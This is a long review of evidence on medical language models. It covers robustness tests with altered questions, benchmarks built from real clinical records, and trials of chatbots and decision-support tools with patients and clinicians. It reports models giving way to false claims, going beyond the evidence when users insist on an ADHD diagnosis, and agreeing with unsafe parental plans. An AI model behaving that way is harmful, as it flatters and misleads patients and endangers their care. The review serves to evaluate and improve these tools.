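A fair comparison would give doctors and models the same altered cases under the same conditions, including the same access to reference books or the internet. This comparison would matter most for tools that work in place of a clinician. When a clinician checks the model's advice, a hospital also needs to know whether the two make the same mistakes. A false line in a medical record could mislead both, and the check would then offer little protection.

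### How realistic the tests are

Chang and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of how robust language models are in medicine, published up to September 2025. Two physicians judged whether each study used questions that a practising clinician might plausibly ask in ordinary work. They distinguished misleading inputs, such as incomplete or contradictory information, from adversarial ones that someone designs to exploit a weakness. Eleven studies (33%) used clearly plausible questions, three were mixed, and 19 used implausible ones, usually because they relied on a deliberate deception that would not arise in care. The implausible group included MedFuzz, Pan's preprint, and the studies by Omar and Chen. Zhu's cancer questions counted as plausible.

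This seriously limits the evidence as a guide to everyday failure rates. But the review's standard reflects how clinicians use models, and it gives each study a single rating. It rated a study of small talk as implausible, although patients often go off topic when they describe their symptoms. If a tool is open to the public, some people will also deliberately try to break it, as Utah's outside testers did with Doctronic. Adversarial tests are therefore more realistic for such a tool than for software that drafts letters inside a hospital.

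Pan and colleagues ranked their changes by plausibility, with data-entry errors and patients' misinformation at the top and question inversion at the bottom. Question inversion, which did the most damage on MedQA, is therefore the change least likely to occur in a clinic, and the 94% combines it with much more ordinary problems. The HealthBench result is better evidence about clinical use because it leaves out question inversion. Tests on unedited records and patients' own messages are better still, because nobody has to guess what a realistic change looks like.

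### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies are old. The model versions in Pan's study that have a stated date are from August 2024 to June 2025. Bedi and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025, and MedFuzz used models from 2024. MedMisBench includes the newest models, the latest of which are from early 2026. None of the four studies includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.

There are some signs of progress. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer, lost far fewer answers in Bedi's test than the other four models. In Pan's test, only DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini often lasted beyond the third round. If this trend continued, Pan's 94% would overstate the weakness of current models, perhaps by a lot.

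MedMisBench gives a less encouraging picture, because more reasoning helped some models and hurt others.

| Model | Amount of reasoning | Accuracy on original questions | Correct answers lost after one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 74.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 81.3% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 83.1% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 83.5% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Minimal | 71.0% | 37.5% |
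| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Medium | 77.6% | 54.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on the original questions but lost nearly two-thirds of its correct answers when the questions were altered. With extra reasoning, Flash-Lite gained more than six points on the original questions but became much easier to mislead. A hospital that chose between these models by their original scores could pick the one that a false guideline would mislead most often.

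Later models may handle altered questions better, but their benchmark scores cannot confirm it. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, October 2026) describes a study in which even advanced models fell short on key measures of safety and trustworthiness in medicine. That finding is broader than sensitivity to altered questions, so it does not show whether the newest models are still as easy to mislead.

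A published set of altered questions will also become less useful over time. Developers can train on the six changes, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, and a model may then learn to spot an impossible temperature without getting better at spotting a wrong dose. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, try to avoid this with a benchmark that can produce new questions on demand. Six leading models take part in a round-robin. New questions make memorised answers less useful, but evaluators still need tests with false or distracting information, because new exam questions can lack such information just as old ones can.

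A hospital that wants to test a current model could alter a few hundred of its own past messages. It would choose the changes in advance, roughly in proportion to how often its staff see such problems, and have doctors confirm the right answer to each altered message. It would also run every original message twice to measure how often the model changes its advice on an identical message. If the advice became unsafe in 2% of the repeated originals and 9% of the altered messages, the changes would account for about seven percentage points. That figure would be smaller than 94%, but much easier to use in deciding whether to release the model.

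## How models perform on real records and patients' own words

Hospital records and patients' messages already contain many of the problems that researchers add to exam questions on purpose. Here is one invented patient, described in three ways. An exam might introduce her like this:

> A 67-year-old woman takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation. Five days ago she started trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary infection. Since yesterday her stools have been black. Her INR is 6.8; three weeks ago it was 2.4. What best explains the change in her INR?

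A hospital note dated 25 March might read:

> 67F, AF on warf, T2DM, HTN. Tired, "dark BMs" x1d. No CP/SOB. UTI last wk, OOH GP gave TMP-SMX. Meds: warf 5 od, metf 1g bd, ramipril 5 od. INR 2.4 (4/3), stable, cont same dose. Imp: ?viral. Bloods sent.

And she might write to a chatbot herself:

> hi im 67 and on blood thinners for my heart. been wiped out since yesterday and my poo is really dark, is that my iron tablets?? had a water infection last week but the tablets sorted it. dont want to bother the doctor if its nothing

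Warfarin slows clotting, and the INR measures by how much. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, and black stools suggest bleeding in the gut, so she needs to go to hospital now.

The exam question gives both drugs and both INR results, so a model only has to know how they are connected. In the note, the only INR dates from before the antibiotic, and the writer has copied "cont same dose" along with it. The list of medicines also omits the antibiotic. The message names neither drug and suggests a harmless explanation, which is plausible because iron tablets darken stools. A chatbot that answered only her question could say yes, and she could stay at home as a result.

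### BRIDGE and the score of 44.8

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks that use real clinical text in nine languages. Of these tasks, 68 draw on hospital records and case reports, and 19 on online consultations between patients and doctors. The tasks include picking out symptoms, predicting a diagnosis and assigning billing codes. Each model attempted every task in three ways: with instructions alone, with a request to reason step by step, and with five worked examples.

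With instructions alone, the best model on BRIDGE, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 44.8 out of 100. *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the work, contrasts this with a score of 92 on medical exams and attributes both scores to one model. In the paper, DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on the exams and 44.2 on BRIDGE. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) went further, reporting that the strongest model had handled fewer than half of the tasks.

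The two scores can't be compared directly because they are on different scales. An exam score is a pass rate, but the BRIDGE score averages several different measures, so it is not a share of tasks or questions. The table gives the best result for each kind of task when models received only instructions.

| Kind of task | What the score measures | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | Share right | 87.6 |
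| Sorting texts into categories, such as diagnoses | Share right | 70.9 |
| Finding symptoms, diseases and tests in a text | Balance of missed and false items | 49.4 |
| Judging how similar two texts are | Share right | 48.5 |
| Summarising notes | Wording shared with a reference summary | 34.7 |
| Finding items along with details such as severity | Balance of missed and false items | 31.8 |
| Answering health questions | Wording shared with a reference answer | 18.4 |
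| Assigning standard medical codes | Share right, or balance of missed and false items | 9.9 |

If BRIDGE had included more tasks of the kinds at the top of the table, the same models would have scored much higher overall.

Shared wording is a particularly poor measure of medical advice. Suppose the reference answer to the woman's message is "This is not safe to watch at home." A model that replied "This is safe to watch at home" would score more than 80 out of 100, although its advice could kill her. The reply "You need emergency care today" would score zero. A good doctor could also score badly on these tasks. BRIDGE has no human scores, so nobody knows how far 44.8 is from a doctor's score.

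Scores were also low partly because some answers were in the wrong format, which scored zero on some tasks and counted as a random guess on others. Adding five worked examples improved the scores of 91 of the 95 models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study. Five randomly chosen examples can't teach a model much medicine, so they probably helped mainly by showing the required format. A hospital could easily supply such examples, so 55.5 is probably a fairer estimate of what these models could do.

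BRIDGE is more informative when it compares closely related models on the same tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a small model with additional medical training, scored 20.2, while its general version scored 29.0. Wu and colleagues suspect that many medical models learned mostly from journal articles and question sets, with too little text from patient records. Hospitals should not assume that a medical model will handle their notes better than a general one.

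The models tested are now old. The project's public leaderboard, *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)*, covers 107 models, but the newest proprietary model it names is Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 44.8 figure is therefore a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would perform.

### Key points in heart care

*CardioBench* tests newer models and has a better way of scoring free text. Its 2,263 items come from the records of one Shanghai hospital. Sixteen cardiologists wrote reference answers and listed the key points each answer had to cover, and two senior colleagues checked their work. For free-text tasks, the score combines the share of key points covered with a rating of the answer's overall quality.

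On CardioBench, GPT-5.4 scored highest of seven models, with 62.6 out of 100. The models were best at organising test reports into a patient's record, averaging 86.4. On BRIDGE, the best score for summarising notes was 34.7. The two tasks aren't identical and the CardioBench models are newer, but the scoring method probably explains much of the difference between 86.4 and 34.7.

The ratings for overall quality and the coverage of key points often differed, by about 52 points for emergency treatment and 49 for treatment plans, presumably because well-written answers left out steps that the cardiologists considered necessary. This is a concern for hospitals that rely on doctors to check a model's drafts, since a busy doctor may judge a draft by its overall quality and approve it. NOHARM also found that most severe errors were omissions.

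The models averaged 17.3% on 215 ethics questions with five options each, one of their lowest scores and below the 20% expected from random guessing. Models that can write a sound treatment plan should do better than chance, so the questions, the answer key or the scoring may be at fault. The average was just as low for reading images of heart tracings, but that is a different skill from reading text.

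Even benchmarks made from real records are tidier than the records. The CardioBench researchers excluded cases that lacked information needed for the answer or had contradictions they could not resolve. Wu and colleagues condensed some records into templates with headings such as "Chief Complaint". Both choices are reasonable because a test needs a defensible right answer. But a model in a hospital will also face cases like those excluded, and the right response to some of them is to point out the contradiction.

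### Misspelt, reworded and missing words

Models seem to cope with bad spelling better than one might expect. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, added typing errors to text, replaced words with others that sound alike (such as "decease" for "disease"), or removed words. The study tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical language model, on classifying the mood of tweets and sorting medical abstracts by disease. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about medical notes.

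Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of the 270 combinations of model, task, measure and alteration, and fell by more than half in 15. Removing words reduced performance the most, which makes sense because a misspelt word usually still carries its meaning. A model can work out which drug the woman takes from "warferin" but not from "blood thinners".

None of the 15 large drops occurred on questions about medical notes. Some alterations were much heavier than anything a patient would send, changing up to half the characters. Both facts are reassuring, but none of the three tasks required a model to give medical advice. A 5% fall, which Joshi counts as stable, could also be unacceptable in an emergency service.

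Rearranging a question's sentences may affect models more than replacing its words. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) used a program to reword multiple-choice exam questions from MedMCQA and found that models usually handled synonyms but often failed when the sentences were rearranged. In one example, a 72-year-old smoker has a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. When the program replaced some of the words, the model still chose the right lung disease but did not follow the formatting instructions. When the program rearranged the sentences, the model chose fluid on the lungs instead.

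Alkaeed's results are weak evidence about current models because the models tested were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several medical models of similar age or older. The program also made questionable substitutions, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the chest) with "stethoscope", so some of the failures may have been reasonable responses to a garbled question.

### Patients who are already convinced

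Patients' mistaken beliefs did relatively little damage in MedMisBench, but each one appeared only once. *When conviction outpaces evidence* examines what happens when users keep insisting. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios about adults who wonder whether they have ADHD, each with two versions of a five-message conversation. The user gradually supplied more clinical evidence in one version and became more certain without supplying any in the other.

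Three models each went through all the conversations twice and produced 1,440 responses, 720 for each type of user. They went beyond what the evidence could support in 22.2% of responses to the increasingly certain users, compared with 9.6% for users who supplied evidence. The conversations were scripted, so they do not show how often real users would press a chatbot in this way. But it is ordinary for a patient to have already decided on a diagnosis, and exam questions do not test how a model responds when that patient insists.

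A model can also misunderstand an innocent question. *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia* describes an answer from Perplexity, an AI search tool, about breastfeeding before a child's operation. The answer began with a prominent "no", probably because the model had confused fasting before the anaesthetic with weaning, and gave detailed fasting instructions further down. A parent who stopped reading at "no" could feed the child too close to the operation, and the child could inhale milk under anaesthetic. A program that checked only whether the instructions appeared in the answer would score it as fully correct.

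### Models that are nearly always right

*Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in the Journal of Medical Internet Research that tested language models' advice to parents and other carers about children's eyesight and ADHD. The two problems are easy to confuse because a child who cannot see the board may seem inattentive. The researchers screened ten families of models with a 200-item benchmark and kept the best four, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two clinicians then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

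| Stage | Answers with the right pathway for the child | Answers that failed on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | 477 of 480 (99.4%) | 8 of 480 (1.7%) |
| Complex scenarios | 339 of 360 (94.2%) | 13 of 360 (3.6%) |

Three answers to the standard questions had the wrong pathway, but eight failed on safety. At least five answers therefore had the right pathway but still contained something unsafe. For instance, a model could correctly recommend an eye test but also agree with a parent's plan to change the child's ADHD medicine.

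In the complex scenarios, nine of the 120 answers to prompts that the researchers designed to invite risky advice were failures (7.5%), compared with four of the other 240 answers (1.7%).

All eight failures on the standard questions came from two groups of similar questions, and all 13 in the complex scenarios came from two scenarios. If the 480 answers covered 40 groups of 12, the overall failure rate would be 1.7%, but the rate across the two groups with failures would be 8 out of 24, or one in three. A parent with that kind of question would run a serious risk of getting a failed answer, and rewording the question might not help.

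Clustering also makes the test much less informative about questions it did not include. If the 480 answers were independent, eight failures would suggest a true failure rate between about 0.7% and 3.3%. But the eight failures came from only two of the 40 kinds of question. Even if those 40 were a random sample of everything parents ask, the share of unsafe kinds could be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%. For the same reason, the study could not reliably rank the four models by safety.

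One advantage of clustered failures is that a hospital can build a safeguard around them. Yesil recommends firm limits on high-risk topics, such as carers changing a child's medicine. The chatbot could pass every such question to a nurse. A hospital is more likely to find these clusters by testing many different kinds of question than by rephrasing the same few hundred.

The results support Zhang's view that benchmarks should be used only to choose candidates. The 200-item benchmark screened out weaker models, but the four that passed still gave unsafe advice.

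### Children, older adults and other languages

Young children rarely appear in the tests. AJMC's *LLMs Show Promise in Pediatric Care but Need More Safety, Efficacy Research* (2026) reports on a review of 40 studies of language models in children's medicine. Few of the studies gave the children's ages, and only nine datasets included any children aged five or under. A hospital looking for evidence about feverish newborns would find very little, even among paediatric studies.

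Older people have similar reasons for caution. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested three chatbots on questions that older patients and their carers might ask. Reviewers who did not know which chatbot had answered accepted about three-quarters of the answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, and 60% of those from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. Most of the rejected answers failed on at least two criteria, and even the best chatbot made some major safety errors. The study did not include younger patients' questions, so it cannot show that the chatbots serve older people worse.

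BRIDGE provides a much cleaner comparison for language because it includes both an English task, in which a model decides whether one clinical statement follows from another, and a full Russian translation of that task. All 95 models did better in English. The medicine and the scoring are the same in both versions, so the drop must come from the models' weaker Russian, flaws in the translation, or both. Translation flaws alone are unlikely to explain a drop across every model.

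The best model also depended on the language. Gemini 1.5 Pro led in English, GPT-4o in Norwegian and Japanese, and Qwen2.5-72B in French. BRIDGE has only three tasks each in Norwegian and French, so those rankings are uncertain. Still, a hospital in Oslo would have little reason to rely on an English ranking, and even less on scores from an American licensing exam.

### What better models can fix

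Newer and larger models generally did better on BRIDGE. The Qwen3 models consistently beat their Qwen2 predecessors, and larger versions of DeepSeek-R1 beat smaller ones. But Llama 4 Scout scored 35.1, almost five points below the older Llama 3.3 70B. Prompting models to reason step by step helped only 11 of the 95 models, although models trained to reason at length did well.

If this trend has continued, current models should be better at reading abbreviations, following the required format and working in languages other than English. Medical coding may improve faster with a program that can look up the official codes than with a better model that has to produce them from memory.

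Rare kinds of failure are harder to judge. The four models in the children's study were much newer than those in BRIDGE and almost always right, but their remaining failures were dangerous. Such failures also become harder to find as average performance improves.

A model cannot find a missing fact by reading the text better. The hospital can partly solve this by connecting the model to its laboratory system, so that the model receives the woman's new INR as soon as it is ready instead of relying on the one copied from 4 March. At home, there is no new INR because nobody has taken her blood. The chatbot has to ask which blood thinner she takes and what tablets she had for the infection, and it has to tell her to go to hospital even if she doesn't know.

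## What changes when patients and clinicians use the model

A score for the model alone doesn't measure how people respond to its advice. Even if the chatbot asks the woman on warfarin the right questions and tells her to go to hospital, she might decide that her iron tablets explain her symptoms and stay at home. A doctor who receives the same advice might skim past it, or reject it for a good reason. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how well people do with a model's help.

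### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read about a medical problem and imagined it had started while they were at home. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that informed their choice.

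Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain them. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

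| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using one of the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group but were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If 34% of chatbot users named one, about 48% of the control group did. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

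The fall from 95% to 34% in naming the condition attracts the most attention, but a parent can take a baby to hospital without naming the infection. Accuracy on the level of care fell by only about 12 points, and the models alone were wrong about it in more than four cases in ten. A test of the models alone would have exposed much of that problem if it had covered what the patient should do as well as the diagnosis.

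The participants were not ill, which limits the study in ways that are hard to predict. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to read a long answer.

### Where the conversations went wrong

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those participants later mentioned more symptoms. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

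Even when a model mentioned the right condition, participants often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7% of the listed conditions correct. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Two cheaper kinds of test failed to predict these results. For one, Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions matched to a scenario, but fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right.

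The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. When simulated patients were 10 points better at choosing the level of care in one scenario than in another, real people were only two or three points better. How often simulated patients named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did. Sivanathan and colleagues were therefore right to treat a pass on simulated patients as only a first requirement.

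However, this comparison is mostly between easy and hard scenarios. Three models are too few to show whether a higher-scoring model gives its users better results, which a hospital choosing between models would want to know.

### From 95% to 34% in three steps

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman and colleagues use Bean's data to work out what accounts for the 61-point drop. They start with the benchmark and change one thing at a time to make it more like actual use.

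| What the model or person had to do | Relevant condition named | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers the doctors' full description | 95% | |
| Model answers one message in a participant's own words | 83% | 12 |
| Model holds a conversation with the participant | 64% | 19 |
| Participant gives the final answer | 34% | 30 |

The method treats the gap as a sum. If R_B is performance on the benchmark and R_D is performance in use, then:

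R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a

Each Γ_a is the change in performance when the researchers drop one of the benchmark's assumptions, a. The three changes here are −12, −19 and −30.

Raman and colleagues call the first two assumptions *task assumptions*. They concern whether test conversations resemble real ones, so a researcher can check them by collecting real conversations and comparing them with the test. A multi-turn benchmark built from patients' own messages would remove most of this part of the gap.

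The third is an *outcome assumption*, that the right answer from the model leads to the right decision by the patient. Conversations alone cannot confirm this because the patient decides afterwards, so researchers have to observe what people do. Another outcome assumption is that a convenient measure, such as a reviewer's opinion of a doctor's notes, reflects patients' health.

The roughly equal split between the two kinds depends on the order of the steps. The participants' final answers were right about 53% as often as the conversations (34/64). If that proportional loss came first, it would lower the score by 44.5 points, from 95% to about 50.5%, leaving only 16.5 points for the wording and the conversation combined. Raman and colleagues accept that individual shares depend on the order, and intend the method as a rough guide to which assumptions to test first.

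The results also depend on how the conversations are scored. Bean and colleagues found that a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, slightly more than the 64% in the table. All the figures come from one study of 2024 models. Newer models' performance may drop less in conversation, particularly if they interview the patient before offering a diagnosis, as Sivanathan and colleagues' evidence suggests, but people might still not act on the advice.

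### Writing the assumptions down

Raman and colleagues propose that every benchmark come with a *BenchmarkCard*, a short form on which its designers state what it assumes. A hospital then goes through the card and notes which assumptions hold for its own use. A card for MedQA, with a hospital's notes about the chatbot for parents, might look like this:

| Question | MedQA | Does this hold for the parents' chatbot? |
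|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Exam writers | No, parents write the messages |
| Does each case contain the facts needed? | Yes | Often not |
| Is it one question or a conversation? | One question | No, parents can reply |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, the parent decides |
| What does the score measure? | Agreement with an answer key | No, the hospital wants sick babies to reach a doctor in time |

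The first three questions are about task assumptions, and the last two are about outcome assumptions. The card would make it harder for a company to present a MedQA score as evidence about parents, though it would not make MedQA a better test.

Raman and colleagues call the hospital's next steps *staged evaluation*. The hospital collects real conversations, measures how much lower the model scores on them than on the benchmark, and improves the model until the gap is acceptably small. It then ranks its assumptions about outcomes by how much they could matter and how much evidence already exists, and tests the most important ones with behavioural studies or randomised trials.

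Raman and colleagues think a few samples are enough to check the task assumptions, but that is true only of large gaps. A hospital could detect a fall from 95% to 83% with about 100 cases of each kind, but would need about 760 of each to detect a fall from 99% to 97%. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that no one has shown that hospitals with BenchmarkCards make better decisions.

### Better notes do not always mean better care

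The studies of clinicians show why the choice of outcome matters. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a physician. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the electronic record as the clinician fills it in. A green light means the tool found no concerns, and a yellow light offers optional advice. A red alert appears on the screen, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

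*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. For every 100 visits, about 5.5 fewer had a diagnostic error and 7.2 fewer had a treatment error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

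The results are encouraging, although several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. The physicians also judged the care from the records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the records more than the care.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model's comments improved community health workers' plans for their patients. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, the health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a plan for each, and revised it after receiving the model's comments. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Later the physician compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which.

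The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. Revised plans were slightly less likely to omit a needed medicine but included more tests the physicians considered useless.

Academic physicians who had never met the patients also reviewed the plans for 59 of them. They judged that the model's advice had reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients saw a fall of only 3.6 points, which could be chance. The academics may have been right in some cases, because much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and their greater training may have given them a better sense of the long-term danger. Even so, anyone who had asked only the academics would have concluded that the model helped a great deal.

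The model's advice led health workers to order 27 more laboratory tests for anaemia, of which one was positive (3.7%). The researchers' own broad screening found anaemia in 10.9% of patients, so the model was worse than a simple check of symptoms at choosing whom to test. But its advice also led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative.

#### A randomised trial in Kenya

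Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues have since tested Penda's tool in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, June 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

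Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. For every 1,000 patients, the tool might prevent as many as 13 failures or cause one.

The notes improved again. The odds that an expert panel approved the recorded diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the result for treatment plans was similar. But the researchers found no difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or gave malaria drugs wrongly.

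The tool may still be useful. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The tool cost about four US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents it appeared to save on antibiotics. Its advice did not appear to cause any deaths or hospital admissions, but detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

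A small average effect can also include large benefits for a few people. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer says the tool prompted her to listen to an infant's heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

*AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (University of Birmingham) describes the trial as one of the first randomised trials of whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. Other randomised trials also appeared in 2026. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot for patients moving from primary care to a specialist. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared usual care with care assisted by Google's chatbot AMIE. Such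 trials are still rare but clearly feasible.

### How well clinicians check the advice

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to catch the model's mistakes, which works only if the clinician rejects bad advice more often than good advice. To measure this, Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify each recommendation by whether it would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, so the figures are approximate.

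| Effect of the recommendation | Made per 1,000 patients | Followed | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings the plan closer to the physician's | 1,980 | 739 | 37% |
| Takes it further away | 1,324 | 444 | 34% |
| Unclear | 453 | 87 | 19% |

The health workers rejected about two-thirds of the bad advice, but they also rejected nearly as large a share of the good advice, so their checking did little to separate the two. They said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and reported a model error in only 0.5%. They had to write an explanation for each error they reported, which may have discouraged them from reporting. Either way, a hospital that relied on staff satisfaction would have learned very little about the quality of the advice.

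People can also turn good advice into a mistake. The model told one health worker to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug.

In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. The more common problem was that clinicians did not fully act on sound warnings.

| What the panel assessed | Result |
|---|---|
| Advice was definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
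| Advice was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Clinician's response was not justified | 71.6% |

The advice was sound in 918 of the 1,000 cases and the clinician's response was unjustified in 716, so clinicians must have responded unjustifiably to sound advice in at least 634. In the panel's view, these clinicians could have improved their patients' care by trusting the tool more. The health workers in Nigeria would have gained less from simply trusting theirs, because 35% of its recommendations departed from the physician's plan. How much clinicians should defer to a model depends on how good its advice is in their own clinic, which a benchmark from elsewhere may not measure.

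The design of the tool also affects how clinicians use it. With Penda's first version, clinicians had to press a button to ask for advice. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. The later version ran automatically. During the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in which it initially raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes it flagged. A benchmark would not measure that benefit, or a gradual loss of skill among clinicians who came to depend on the tool.

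### A chatbot with a doctor watching

A stricter check is to have a doctor follow every conversation as it happens. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) did this at a primary care practice in Boston. AMIE took a history by text from patients with urgent-care appointments, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. One hundred patients finished the conversation, and 98 of them attended the appointment.

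The supervising doctors could stop a conversation if they saw a risk of harm or serious distress, but never needed to. They did speak to three patients. One doctor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could be as high as about 3%. The three exchanges suggest that patients left alone with AMIE might have missed something useful.

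AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 of the 98 cases (90%), and its first choice was right in 55 (56%). However, the treating doctors had access to AMIE's list before they saw the patient, and in 52 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the final diagnoses that the researchers used to judge it.

Other doctors compared AMIE's plans with those of the treating doctors without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the treating doctors' plans as more practical and better value. Nobody acted on AMIE's plans, and the study had no group of patients who went without the chatbot. The study therefore shows that patients can use AMIE safely under close supervision, but not whether AMIE improves their care.

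The patients were also easier to serve than the general public. They spoke English, had one main complaint and used a computer instead of a phone. The study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems. Even in this study, the treating doctors said in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's summary or transcript before the appointment. A hospital that relies on its doctors to correct the history a chatbot takes should first find out how many of them read it.

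### What would show that a score is enough

Raman and colleagues suggest a condition under which a test of the model would be sufficient. If patients nearly always follow the advice, a hospital can judge the result from the quality of the advice alone. Let s be the share of cases in which the advice is right, f the share of patients who follow it, and b the share of the others who choose correctly on their own. If people are equally likely to follow right and wrong advice, the share of patients who make the right choice is:

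f × s + (1 − f) × b

Suppose half of the people who ignore the chatbot choose correctly anyway. The table shows the effect of a new version that raises the share of correct advice from 90% to 98%.

| Patients who follow the advice | Right choices with the old version | Right choices with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88.0% | 95.6% |
| 30% | 62.0% | 64.4% |

In the first row, patients' outcomes depend almost entirely on the model's score. In the second, an eight-point improvement in the model improves outcomes by only 2.4 points, and the hospital would do better to find out why so few patients follow the advice. Raman and colleagues note that a hospital can sometimes change the setting so that the assumption holds, for instance by sending reminders. A chatbot that books the urgent appointment itself would also leave the patient with less to do.

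To rely on the score, the hospital would have to show that f and b stay about the same from one version to the next. It could test this by predicting what patients will choose when they use each new version, as it would predict a model's errors before a shadow deployment. If the predictions were accurate for several versions in a row, including for the most dangerous errors, the hospital could reasonably release the next version on its score alone. It would have to start again if the chatbot's style or its users changed much. A more persuasive model, for example, would raise f for wrong advice as well as right advice.

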